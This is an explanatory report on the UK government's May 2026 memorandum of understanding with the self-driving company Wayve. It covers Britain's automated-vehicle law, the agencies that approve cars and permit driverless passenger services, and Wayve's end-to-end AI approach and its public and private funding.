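# The UK government's 2026 partnership with Wayve on self-driving cars

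## What was signed, and the terms needed to follow it

On 12 May 2026 the UK's Department for Business and Trade and Wayve, a London company that develops artificial intelligence that drives cars, signed a memorandum of understanding on self-driving vehicles. They said they intended to work together on research, moving the technology from road tests into commercial service, and building more of it in Britain. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits no public money.

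A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do. Governments tend to use one to record a relationship without writing a contract. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) stated in the closing paragraph of the published text that this memorandum is not a contract, and that any later funding or commercial arrangement would have to go through the ordinary law and government processes. Wayve therefore could not sue the department for failing to help it, and the department could not force Wayve to build a factory or employ a set number of people. The published text is abridged, and the department supplies the full version on request.

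Officials described the agreement in two different ways on the same day. The UK government's press release, *Government and Wayve sign partnership to accelerate Britain’s self driving future*, lists shared research first, covering safety assurance, large-scale simulation, and fitting self-driving technology into cars ready for production. The web page that introduces the text, the Department for Business and Trade's *Summary of Memorandum of Understanding between DBT and Wayve* (2026), gives the objectives as trade, exports and investment, which are closer to the department's ordinary work.

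### Who controls what

The Department for Business and Trade helps companies invest, grow and export, according to PAVE UK, a public-education campaign on automated vehicles that the department co-founded. The department is also one of the joint delivery bodies for the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*, the work of bringing the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into force. It can press a company's case inside government, but it does not approve vehicles or license transport services.

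A different minister, the Secretary of State for Transport, is responsible for the national approvals, although Scottish and Welsh ministers decide on taxi-like services in their own countries. The press release of 12 May quoted Business Secretary Peter Kyle, Science and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, but no transport minister.

The Department for Transport makes policy on self-driving cars through its Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, which describes its job as delivering the programme to put the 2024 Act into effect. The Centre is now wholly part of that department, but some older pages, including PAVE UK's, still call it a joint unit with a former business department. Readers of those pages could easily think, wrongly, that the department that signed with Wayve also helps to run the unit that writes the rules.

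Two agencies of the Department for Transport handle approvals. The Vehicle Certification Agency is responsible for the car. It already checks new models of ordinary vehicles against technical standards, and the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a guide for local authorities, also gives it the task of assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully. The agency also issues vehicle special orders, which are exemptions from rules that assume a vehicle has a driver. One such rule forbids leaving a running motor vehicle unattended, so a car driving with nobody in it would break it. If the vehicle passes the assessment, the Secretary of State for Transport can add it to an official list of self-driving vehicles.

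The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles applications for automated passenger services permits, which allow a company to carry passengers in vehicles that drive themselves or that it is developing to do so. The agency decides on applications for the Secretary of State, monitors the permitted services, and can suspend or withdraw a permit. It already has much the same role for lorry and bus operators. A company that wants to run taxis without a driver therefore needs approval for the car from a different agency, as well as a permit from the DVSA.

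In London it also needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority. TfL licenses the city's black cabs and its private hire cars, the pre-booked kind that people order through Uber, but it has less power over driverless taxis. DVSA issues the permits for taxi-like services, and needs TfL's consent to grant one in London. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* shows that this was still true in November 2026, when London's mayor was asking for more power. According to the guide for local authorities, they don't need to assess whether the car can drive safely, because the two national agencies do that. They can consider, for example, where the cars would pick people up, what they would do between fares, and whether the service fits local transport plans.

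Simon Connick, a deputy director at the Centre, explained to the London Assembly in a June 2026 letter why London's taxi regulator does not simply license driverless taxis (Connick, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*). He cited a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reform, which found that existing licence categories suit driverless vehicles badly. Hiring a car from a car club now differs from booking a minicab because the minicab comes with a driver, but that difference will disappear once hired cars can drive themselves. Connick also argued that safety standards should be the same across Great Britain. That argument is easier to accept for the car than for the service, and the consent power is a concession to how much streets and traffic differ from place to place.

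TfL has even less say over road testing. Companies do not need permits or approvals to test on public roads as long as they stay within existing law, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* page, so in most cases nobody has to give permission. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) instead says that the government gives permission for tests and TfL has no say. TfL (2025) wrote more cautiously that organisations "do not always need permission" from it. TfL does have power once a company starts carrying paying passengers in a car with a driver, because that is private hire work, which TfL licenses. In August 2026 TfL used that power to approve up to 15 Wayve cars for a year, each with a licensed private hire driver at the wheel, as the London Assembly Transport Committee noted at the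 time.

### One journey, driven three ways

Suppose a woman in Camden has an appointment at St Thomas' Hospital, just across Westminster Bridge from Big Ben.

On the first occasion she drives her own car. Adaptive cruise control keeps her distance from the van in front, and lane-keeping assistance nudges the wheel when she drifts. This is driver assistance, in which the features do some of the driving and she does the rest, including every junction. The UK government's *Highway Code* makes her responsible for the driving at all times, even if the car runs into the back of a bus with the cruise control on.

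A passenger who books through Uber may get one of Wayve's cars, with a driver in the front seat. The software steers, brakes, waits at traffic lights and chooses when to enter a roundabout, while the driver watches the road with hands close to the wheel. This is supervised automation. The driver may need to take over, as the operator briefly did at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration on 1 September 2026, reported by AFP in The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), the licensed driver must stay in the driver's seat, ready to step in, and is legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, including when the software is driving.

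The car on the third trip is self-driving, with an empty driver's seat and nobody watching the road remotely. The passenger is not responsible for how the car behaves, and there is no driver, so the law must assign responsibility to someone else. A 2018 Act makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. For the early services, the company with the permit and any partners must also keep the software up to date, maintain the cars and respond when something goes wrong. The government intends to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. From then on, a company, probably the developer or the manufacturer, will be responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving standards.

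In one version of the third trip, she owns the car and sits behind the wheel. On roads where the self-driving function works, she could turn her attention away and would not be responsible for the driving. She would still have to stay in the seat, stay awake and take over when the car prompted her, and from that moment she would be responsible again. The Highway Code already contains rules for this case, but they applied to no cars when Wayve and the department signed, because the UK government's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) listed none.

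A two-part legal test separates the second trip from the third. In the words of the 2018 Act, which the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) repeats, a vehicle is driving itself if it is in a mode in which an individual is not controlling it and does not need to monitor it. Wayve's supervised cars meet the first condition for most of a ride but fail the second. A system that still needs somebody to watch it is not self-driving in British law, however well it drives, and the government's guide for local authorities confirms that this applies to every car on test with a responsible driver. Companies and newspapers use terms more loosely. Wayve called its September service the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, and headline writers called it a robotaxi, but both were describing the second trip.

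### Safety driver, trial and pilot

The second and third trips are made possible by an automated driving system, which the Department for Transport defines as hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and reacting to other people on the road, but not choices like when to set off. Cruise control does not qualify because its makers designed it to do only part of the task. An automated driving system may still be limited to certain places or conditions. Officials expect the first approvals to cover particular streets or a single town, or to exclude conditions such as snow.

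A safety driver is a licensed person who must be ready to take control while such a system drives. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* on trialling, in its November 2023 version, has the fullest account of the role. Safety drivers are responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle in both manual and automated mode. They must watch the road and the car's systems constantly, and be able to step in even if the car gives no warning that it needs help. The ban on hand-held phones applies to them as it does to any driver. The department also asks companies to guard against fatigue, if necessary by limiting working hours, because it is hard to stay attentive for long while watching a machine that rarely errs. On 24 June 2026 officials revised the code to simplify and clarify its requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of the department's *Trialling automated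 vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Connick's letter, dated the day before, describes the core requirement as a competent person with the right licence who is "ready, able, and willing" to take control.

British guidance defines a trial as road use of the technology with a safety driver. The code that governs trials is non-statutory, so breaking it is not in itself an offence, but after a crash a court may consider whether the company followed it. The law requires a driver or operator who can resume control, a roadworthy vehicle and insurance. The department also expects each company to fit data recorders, tell the Centre before the trial starts, and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. A company that wants to carry passengers must also meet the licensing rules for doing so.

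A pilot is road use without a safety driver and, unlike a trial, needs the government's agreement beforehand. The car needs a special order and a place on the official list, and a service with passengers is expected to have a permit as well. The company has to show that the system can do the whole driving task alone, at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, whereas for a trial it has to show that the car is safe with a person supervising it.

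A trial, like a pilot, can run with nobody in the driver's seat. The code allows a safety driver to sit outside the vehicle, even at a remote desk, if that person can see the road and override the car at any time. A car supervised this way is still on trial. In a pilot, the department limits remote staff to advising the system, for instance when it meets something it cannot resolve. They are not allowed to control the car, or to watch it so that they can intervene in an emergency.

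A passenger permit also does not always mean a pilot. A company can apply for one to run a trial with safety drivers, as an alternative to an ordinary taxi or private hire licence. A driverless van that carries only parcels would be a pilot but would not need a passenger permit. The 2023 code is addressed to anyone planning to "trial or pilot" the technology, as if the two were much the same, and the sharp distinction dates from the pilot guidance of March 2026. Wayve's London service, which began taking fares on 3 September 2026, is a trial under that distinction. TfL said at the launch that no operator had yet begun the approval process for fully driverless vehicles in the city.

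## Wayve and its public backing, 2017 to April 2026

Amar Shah and Alex Kendall founded Wayve in Cambridge in August 2017 while they were studying for PhDs in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. They started out in a garage. Shah was the first chief executive until he left in 2020, when Kendall, a New Zealander who had led the technology, took over. Kendall told a House of Lords inquiry that getting the government to make self-driving cars legal had been "an impossible task" in the company's early days (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). In February 2026 the business, technology and transport secretaries all praised Wayve in one of its press releases.

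The founders' idea was unfashionable in 2017, when most developers relied on hand-written rules and a large array of sensors, according to *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a profile in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine, Ingenia. Kendall thought that one neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, could learn the whole job from raw data. In a modest first demonstration, a car learned in a day to keep to its lane on quiet country roads, using camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a score for the result.

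Trial and error is poorly suited to busy streets, and a year later Wayve was training its network to copy expert human drivers instead, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). Employees collected less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge, enough for a car to go round the block and obey the traffic lights. In spring 2019, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*, the company showed a car driving on unfamiliar roads using only cameras, a flat map and a learned network.

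A $20 million funding round in November 2019 paid for tests in central London. Wayve had about 200 staff by October 2022. It had about 1,000 by 2026, with test fleets in California, Germany and Japan as well as Britain. But in October 2024, seven years after the company's founding, Kendall told the Lords, "We are yet to ship a product," and he expected it to take a few more years to do so.

### From camera to steering wheel

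A Wayve car carries seven or eight cameras, plus radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Ingenia, the network has to process tens of millions of numbers from these sensors ten times a second. Kendall told MPs on the House of Commons Transport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2022) that the cars follow a route much as a person follows a sat-nav, and must cope on their own if the map is wrong or the phone signal drops.

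The network uses all this to produce a driving plan, meaning the motion the car should make next. More conventional software then turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Wayve's *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) describes older control methods as still very effective at following a planned path, and it rejects the idea, suggested by the name "end-to-end learning", that a neural network alone connects camera to wheel.

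The network learns mainly by imitation. Engineers feed it sensor recordings from real drives, and it proposes a motion. The training software compares the proposal with what the human driver did and adjusts the network's numbers to narrow the gap. After many repetitions, the network can propose sensible motions for scenes that are not in the recordings. Kendall told MPs that at Highbury Corner in north London, his car came up behind a parked bus whose driver waved an arm out of the window, and the car slowed to let the bus pull out. This is one anecdote from the chief executive, but it shows the appeal of the method, since few engineers would think to write a rule for that situation.

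Wayve needs a great deal of driving data for its software to imitate. Its own fleets collect some in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and carmakers and delivery vans belonging to Asda, Ocado and DPD have supplied more. In 2025, Ingenia put the total at tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Near-collisions are too rare and too dangerous to collect this way, so Wayve also generates artificial video of them with a world model called GAIA. Engineers then train a smaller network to reproduce the behaviour of its large network on a computer that fits in a vehicle.

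To release a new version, engineers gather data, train a candidate, test it and put it on the road, then use what happens there to train the next one. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* calls this system a data engine, which keeps retraining the network as the recordings change. Because training changes the whole network, a version that handles roundabouts better might handle something else worse, so developers have to retest old skills along with the new one. Paul Newman, founder of the Oxford self-driving company Oxbotica, appeared beside Kendall in 2022 and told MPs that the technology for assuring such rapid updates still had to be invented.

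### Maps, modules and explanations

The older way of building a self-driving car divides driving into modules. One finds the objects around the car (perception), the next estimates where they will go (prediction), a third chooses a path (planning) and the last operates the controls. People design what passes between the modules and write many of the rules for planning. These cars usually also carry a high-definition map, detailed enough to show each street's lanes and kerbs. City AM's *Wayve raises $1.2bn as self-driving firm gears up for robotaxi launch* includes Waymo, Wayve's American competitor in London, among the companies that take this approach.

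Wayve doesn't use high-definition maps, which cost money to make and go out of date when road layouts change. A company that depends on them has to survey a city before it can open there. Wayve argues that its approach lets one network move to a new city, or a new model of car, with little extra work. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote in The Business Times' *Self-driving startup Wayve raises US$1.5 billion for robotaxi wars* that the approach could give Wayve an edge through flexibility and lower costs "if proved safe and reliable".

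The drawback of a single network is that engineers have no obvious place to look when the car does something odd. If a car with separate modules brakes hard on an empty road, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported an object that wasn't there or the planning module overreacted to a real one. Newman told MPs that his company built its software in layers so that people could work out after an incident why the car did what it did. The first layer registers only that something is there, the next that it is moving, and a higher one that it is a cyclist. He called explainability a foundation of trust.

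In response, Wayve has trained a model called LINGO that can describe the driving in words and answer questions about it. But even a fluent explanation of why a car braked may not match the computation that made it brake. Driving Vision News (2026), whose reporter tried a Wayve car near Stuttgart, remarked that "end-to-end" slogans raise as many questions as they answer.

### Five hundred cities

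In 2025 Wayve set out to show that its software could drive in unfamiliar places. It sent cars to more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, all running one model. It did not retrain the model on any city before testing there, an approach known in machine learning as "zero-shot". According to the British Business Bank, which published the figures when it invested in Wayve, the company had no earlier driving data from 219 of the cities, less than 10 kilometres of data from 260, and less than 100 kilometres from another 81.

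Wayve started testing in the United States in October 2024. Autonomous Vehicle International reported the company's finding that the software approached its British standard after 500 hours of American training data. That is a small amount, but it means the software was worse in America before it had any local data. When the tour reached an unfamiliar American town in 2025, the model had already learned from American roads elsewhere, so the visit did not test it in a new country.

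People also supervised the driving. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities and counts more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas, with hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and back streets in Yokohama. It gives no figure for how often the person at the wheel had to take over, so completing the tour doesn't show how much help the cars needed. Serious crashes are also so rare that 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five full-time drivers, would reveal little about them even if nobody had been supervising.

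The tour is good evidence that the software is portable, because one model drove in hundreds of places without a detailed map of any of them. Portability matters a lot to a company that wants to sell to carmakers worldwide. But the tour is weak evidence about whether the same model could operate without a human driver in any of those places, and a company must show that it can do this before a British pilot scheme.

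### Selling a driver to carmakers

Wayve licenses its software, which it calls the AI Driver, to carmakers and fleet operators. It doesn't build cars or plan to run a large fleet itself. The test cars that Driving Vision News saw in Germany were standard Ford Mustang Mach-Es with Wayve's sensors and computer added. Wayve kept the setup close to production hardware so that carmakers could see how the system might fit their own vehicles.

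Wayve started with grocery delivery. Kendall told MPs in 2022 that a company testing driving software could get started faster with Asda and Ocado than with Uber, because supermarkets owned their vans and Uber did not own its cars. He was then describing vehicles that would eventually run without a driver. By 2026 Wayve's plan covered both robotaxis and private cars. Uber would own and operate the robotaxis, which would use Wayve's software in cars from various manufacturers, beginning with trials in London. From 2027, private buyers would get a less ambitious "hands-off" system that steers and navigates while the driver supervises. Nissan agreed in 2025 to put this system in the next generation of its ProPILOT driver assistance.

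Wayve's first product for car buyers will be driver assistance, though it hopes to sell "eyes-off" and driverless versions of the same software later. Licensing the software to carmakers takes much less capital than owning thousands of cars, but it leaves Wayve dependent on carmakers' decisions about which models get the software and where to build them. This is awkward for a government that hopes for British factories.

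### Who paid for it

Private investors have supplied nearly all of Wayve's funding. The company raised $200 million in January 2022 and $1.05 billion in May 2024. The Japanese firm SoftBank led the second round, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Kendall called that round the largest AI fundraising in British history, in an announcement carried by the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Wayve*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, praised Wayve as a "home-grown, British business" and told reporters that the deal showed the government's economic plan was working, according to Computer Weekly.

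Wayve was a British company, but Kendall told the Lords that October that most of its capital had come from markets like Japan and the United States. He said Wayve had waited three or four months for the government to approve foreign investment, a check he thought was probably sensible but slow. He also said he thought of Wayve as a global organisation.

On 25 February 2026 Wayve (2026) announced that its next, larger round had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion, including the new money. Two venture capital firms, Eclipse of the United States and Balderton of London, led the round with a SoftBank fund. Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber invested again, and Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis joined them. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Nvidia had signed a letter of intent the previous September for a possible $500 million investment, but Wayve's announcement did not list each investor's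 contribution.

Many headlines gave the total as $1.5 billion, which includes $300 million that Uber will pay only if Wayve reaches certain milestones in launching robotaxis. Wayve's announcement did not list the milestones. Uber and Nissan are also customers who want the software to work, so their investment is weaker evidence that it does than an outsider's would be. Even with the full $1.5 billion, Wayve would have far less to spend than Waymo, which raised $16 billion the same month.

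In April 2026 the chip companies AMD and Arm, along with Qualcomm's venture arm, invested another $60 million (about £44 million) to help Wayve run its software on more kinds of automotive computer. Kendall explained that carmakers want a choice of designs and suppliers (Sharecast News, 2026). A manufacturer that already uses Qualcomm chips is unlikely to replace them just to run one supplier's software. The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* treats the sum as an extension of the February round.

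### The state's share

The British Business Bank, a development bank wholly owned by the government, was one of the February investors. It put in £25 million, one of its largest direct equity investments but less than 3% of the round. It already had a small indirect stake through a Balderton fund it had backed in 2019. The bank complained that British institutions were too often absent when promising companies raised large sums, and said it wanted taxpayers to share in the gains. The British state therefore owned a small part of Wayve before the Department for Business and Trade signed the memorandum.

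Business Secretary Peter Kyle called Wayve "a great British business" in the bank's press release, but the release ends with a notice that the investment is not a government endorsement of Wayve or its products. In Wayve's own release, Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander welcomed a "£1.5bn investment". That figure gave a dollar amount as pounds and included conditional money from Uber that had not yet been paid.

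Research grants were much smaller. The UK government's *Make it British* lists £1.9 million for DriveSafeAI, a project that Wayve led with the University of Warwick, though the university gives the figure as £1.8 million. DriveSafeAI was one of 13 projects that shared £18.5 million from a competition to build up British suppliers of self-driving technology. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles ran the competition with Innovate UK, the state funding agency. The partners were to develop methods, tools and datasets for showing that AI in a self-driving car is safe, including end-to-end AI. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, they would also work with regulators on guidance. The government was therefore helping to fund research on how to show that Wayve's method is safe, the hardest question about it, some years before the memorandum made safety assurance a shared aim.

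The bank's stake and this grant together come to a little over 1% of Wayve's total funding, which City AM put at $2.8 billion in February 2026. Tax relief probably mattered more. Kendall told the Lords that the previous government had cut research and development tax credits, then partly reversed the cut within months. He said these changes had shifted Wayve's cash flow by tens of millions of pounds a year, and he asked for stability.

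In 2022 he told MPs that trials funded through Innovate UK helped companies and officials to work together. In 2024, when Wayve had just led a grant-funded project, he told Parliament that Innovate UK's grants to companies were "severely broken" and a poor use of public money. He said the results were largely random and often political, and that a lot of money went to firms that write applications for a living. His criticism was about the application process, so the two statements can both be true.

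### What Wayve asked of Parliament

Wayve sought legislation before funding. The government had promised to legalise self-driving cars by 2025, but the necessary bill was in doubt amid changes of prime minister and transport secretary. Kendall appeared before the Commons Transport Committee on 26 October 2022 and asked for legislation in that session of Parliament. He warned that without it, other countries would get the technology and its benefits first. He also argued that less careful companies might put cars on the road in a country with no legal definition of "safe".

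Kendall told the committee that the technology was not ready. His cars could not yet manage every situation alone, and each would need a safety operator for "the next couple of years". The chair, Huw Merriman, had expected to hear that the technology was ready and waiting for the rules. Kendall's candid answer made his request more reasonable, since he was asking for the law and the technology to be ready at the same time.

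Kendall said Wayve had spent four years talking to the Law Commission about its proposals and that the commission had adopted many of the company's suggestions. Wayve also sponsored the APPG for Self-Driving Vehicles, an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians that described itself as the industry's voice in Parliament. The other sponsors were the insurer AXA, the law firm Burges Salmon and the engineering consultancy WSP.

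When Kendall spoke to a Lords committee on 29 October 2024, Parliament had already passed the Automated Vehicles Act, and his focus had shifted to exports. He wanted British officials to introduce Wayve to regulators in countries like Germany, where it had been relying on its commercial partners for introductions. Lord Knight, a member of the committee, said the Department for Business and Trade already did this for education companies. Kendall replied that it unfortunately did not do so in transport.

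His other request was for British companies and officials to work together on the United Nations committees that write international vehicle rules, and to press other countries to follow the 2024 Act. Wayve co-chaired one of these committees with BMW. He said German and Japanese officials agreed a position with their industries before meetings, while Wayve tended to learn the British position in the meeting itself.

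## The law up to the week of signing, 2018 to May 2026

Britain's first law on self-driving cars, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, dealt with who pays when such a car crashes. The law that Kendall asked MPs for in 2022 was the second.

Someone hurt by an ordinary car usually has to show that its driver was careless. If software was driving, there may be no careless driver, and the victim could have to sue a carmaker over a fault in its code. The 2018 Act lets the victim claim from the car's insurer instead. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists four conditions: the car caused the accident while driving itself, the accident happened on a road or in a public place in Great Britain, the car was insured, and someone suffered damage. The insured person can also claim for their own injuries, which ordinary cover would not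 allow if the crash was their fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The Act probably helps people less if they are hurt by a car with a safety driver. Such a car isn't legally driving itself, and Anthony Gold concludes that the insurer's automatic liability would appear not to apply. A pedestrian hit by one of Wayve's supervised cars would then have to show that somebody, most obviously the safety driver, was negligent. The claim would be simpler if the car had been driving itself with nobody at the wheel.

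Other questions remained open after 2018. If a driverless car ran a red light, there was nobody to prosecute. The minister had to keep a list of cars that could drive themselves "safely", but the Act set no standard for how safe they had to be.

### The Law Commissions' review

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent more than three years on these questions and published a joint report in January 2022. One of the harder questions was whether the person at the wheel of a car that is driving itself must notice a problem such as a burst tyre and take over. The engineering body SAE International thought they must for failures of that kind, and under German law, people were expected to act in "obvious circumstances". The commissions also looked at how France and Australia treated approaching emergency vehicles. They concluded that the person should have no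 duty to respond until the car issued a demand to do so, and they wanted the threshold for self-driving written into law. This is demanding for manufacturers, because a car that relies on its occupant to hear a siren would not meet that threshold.

The commissions also considered how safe a self-driving car should be. The options included requiring it to be safer than the average human driver or as safe as a competent and careful one. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could be safer than average and still drive worse than a careful person. Parliament later chose the competent and careful driver as the standard.

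The commissions consulted on whether a single national system should license the operators of driverless taxis. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, said no, but the commissions recommended a national system. In his letter to the London Assembly, Connick gives two reasons besides the poor fit of existing licences. The licensing requirements would have to be rewritten for cars that drive themselves, and the new requirements would affect safety. The commissions thought this called for expertise and national consistency.

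England has hundreds of taxi licensing authorities, many of them district councils. Under local licensing, each would have had to decide what to require of a remote operations centre, or of a company whose car had stranded a passenger on a dual carriageway. Few councils have staff who could judge such matters, though councils already decide whether minicab companies are fit to run a service.

### The 2024 Act and what waits for 2027

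The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It replaces the single role of driver with several roles. The "authorised self-driving entity" is the company responsible for how the car drives. The "user-in-charge" is a person who must stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over when the car prompts them. If the seat can be empty, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can be both the entity and the operator.

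Most of this could not start until ministers had written detailed regulations, and in December 2025 they were still gathering evidence for them. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the roads minister, Lightwood (2025), asked for views on how to authorise cars, license operators and monitor both on the road. He also asked about sanctions, which will include fines and "redress notices", and about investigators who would study crashes without assigning blame, as their counterparts in aviation and rail do. Liability depends on whether the system was on, so insurers will need a time-stamped record of this from the car. The call for evidence closed in March 2026, two months before the department and Wayve signed.

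The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which will help determine how safe a car must be for authorisation and how officials judge its performance afterwards. Ministers did not publish a draft for consultation until 17 June 2026, five weeks after the memorandum. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists hazard anticipation and obeying traffic rules among the draft's headings. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the government had already decided that explainability did not need a separate principle. That probably helps Wayve, although assessors could still ask how its single network reaches decisions.

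### The decision to start early

On 10 June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward Part 5 of the Act, on passenger permits, to spring 2026, more than a year before the rest. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander told Parliament in *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2025) that this would allow pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver. Ministers hoped that the early start would encourage companies to invest and that small pilots would show the government what the full rules needed to cover.

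Officials therefore had to run pilots without most of the system that the 2024 Act provides. They approved cars using the 2018 Act's list, and used permits and special orders to impose many of the duties that the new entities and operators will later have by law.

| | Pilots, from May 2026 | Full Act, planned for the second half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the car as self-driving | Listing under the 2018 Act | Authorisation under the 2024 Act |
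| Looking after the software and the service | The permit holder and its partners | The self-driving entity for the software, and the licensed operator for daily running |
| Passenger permit | One option alongside ordinary taxi, private hire and bus licences | Officials expect it to be compulsory for services with nobody in the driver's seat |
| Traffic offences | Police and councils enforce as usual, for example by sending a penalty notice to the registered keeper | New civil penalties |

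Even while the permit is optional, it has an advantage over the ordinary licences, because taxi, private hire and bus law does not apply to the service as long as the holder keeps to the area and vehicles in the permit. In its guide for local authorities, the UK government warns that companies may find the older licences "difficult and cumbersome" to use.

A consultation on the draft regulations ran from 21 July to 28 September 2025. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), it drew 169 responses, half of them from individuals. Local authorities sent 25 and trade unions two. Officials made one change as a result, which lets them share more information with the emergency services about how to deal with the vehicles. Lightwood laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026 (*Automated passenger services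 permitting scheme*, 2026).

The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026 came into force on 15 May, three days after the department and Wayve signed the memorandum. Part 5 of the Act took effect the same day through separate regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). Companies therefore could not apply for a permit on the day of signing.

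The permit regulations set the maximum length of a permit and the rules for renewing, changing or withdrawing one. The department instead explained how to apply, and how officials will judge applications, in guidance it published on 31 March. Officials can revise guidance quickly as they learn from the first pilots, but this leaves companies less certain about what they will have to prove.

The regulations could take effect without a vote in Parliament. The House of Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee checks such regulations and flags some of them for members. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that the committee drew these to the special attention of the House on 19 May, four days after they came into force. The committee's *2nd Report* (2026) followed on 22 May. The flag did not stop the scheme, and it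 is not in itself a criticism, because the committee can flag regulations for their political importance as well as for their faults.

Companies could apply from the day that report came out. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) named Wayve as one of the firms the pilots would help and said passengers might be able to book "later this year". Alexander had promised pilots from spring 2026, but only the application process began that spring.

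### Twenty driverless taxis in Bristol

Suppose a company wants to run twenty driverless taxis in Bristol that passengers book through an app. Under the Department for Transport's guidance, it should first talk to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the DVSA and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. These bodies will ask about the car, the driving system, the firms supporting the service and the commercial plan. The company then submits a written application describing the service, including the streets it will cover and the conditions in which the software can drive. Officials may want to see the system drive before they agree to a full assessment.

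The cars need ordinary vehicle approval before the company can register them for normal use. Approval covers either a whole model (type approval) or a single car (individual vehicle approval), and a certificate shows that the vehicle meets the technical rules. A standard electric car with extra cameras could qualify, but a pod with no steering wheel or driver's seat probably could not, because the government has not yet adapted the approval rules to such designs. This favours companies like Wayve that put their software into existing cars.

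#### The special order and the list

The company next applies for a vehicle special order. It must name each rule that its cars cannot obey, explain why, and describe how it will keep the cars safe and lawful without meeting that rule. It must also show that the system drives well enough alone and that the car resists hacking, installs software updates securely and records data about its own safety. The main documents are a safety case and a description of the company's safety management system. Assessors compare these with the UN regulation on automated driving systems, which was still a draft when the guidance came out.

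To check this evidence, assessors audit the company's processes, including how it runs its simulations and tests, and examine the safety case. They then carry out their own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. These tests are spot checks, and a handful of drives could not reveal a fault that causes one crash in millions of miles, so the decision depends heavily on evidence the company produced itself.

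The company also has to prove that it can run the service. It might have to show what happens if a car loses its data connection in a tunnel, and who can get into the control room. The guidance asks for background checks on staff where appropriate, plans to prevent fatigue, and insurance that covers the pilot. Assessors read the paperwork, then visit the site to see whether staff follow it. A company can propose different evidence if the usual kind doesn't suit its system, but it has to explain why it is equivalent.

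If all this succeeds, the Vehicle Certification Agency issues the order on behalf of the transport secretary, who can still refuse. The order identifies each car individually, so the company could not add a twenty-first without the agency knowing. It also requires the company to tell the agency before making certain changes to hardware or software. Officials will decide case by case which changes count. This could matter a great deal for Wayve, because its engineers retrain the whole network to produce a new version. Requiring notice of every retraining would slow updates, but if few require notice, the software on the road could become very different from the version the assessors examined.

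The next step is to list the cars as self-driving, which the same evidence supports. Listing brings them under the 2018 Act's insurance rule. A car's registered keeper can then have the vehicle record changed to show that it is self-driving.

#### The passenger permit

The DVSA can assess the permit application while the other agency is still examining the car. The DVSA wants evidence that the company is of good repute, which could include its record in other cities or countries and any criminal convictions. Accounts, a bank statement or a financial guarantee can show that the company has enough money to run the service properly. Applying is free for now, but the government intends to introduce a fee.

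Much of the remaining evidence concerns things that a taxi driver would normally handle. The company has to explain how a passenger with limited mobility would get out in an emergency, how it would protect child passengers, and what it would do if somebody deliberately disrupted a journey. It needs cameras or some other way to keep passengers safe inside the car, and a way for them to reach staff. The DVSA inspects the operation and the vehicles before the service starts. By law, it must also consider whether the permit would help people learn how to design such services for older and disabled passengers.

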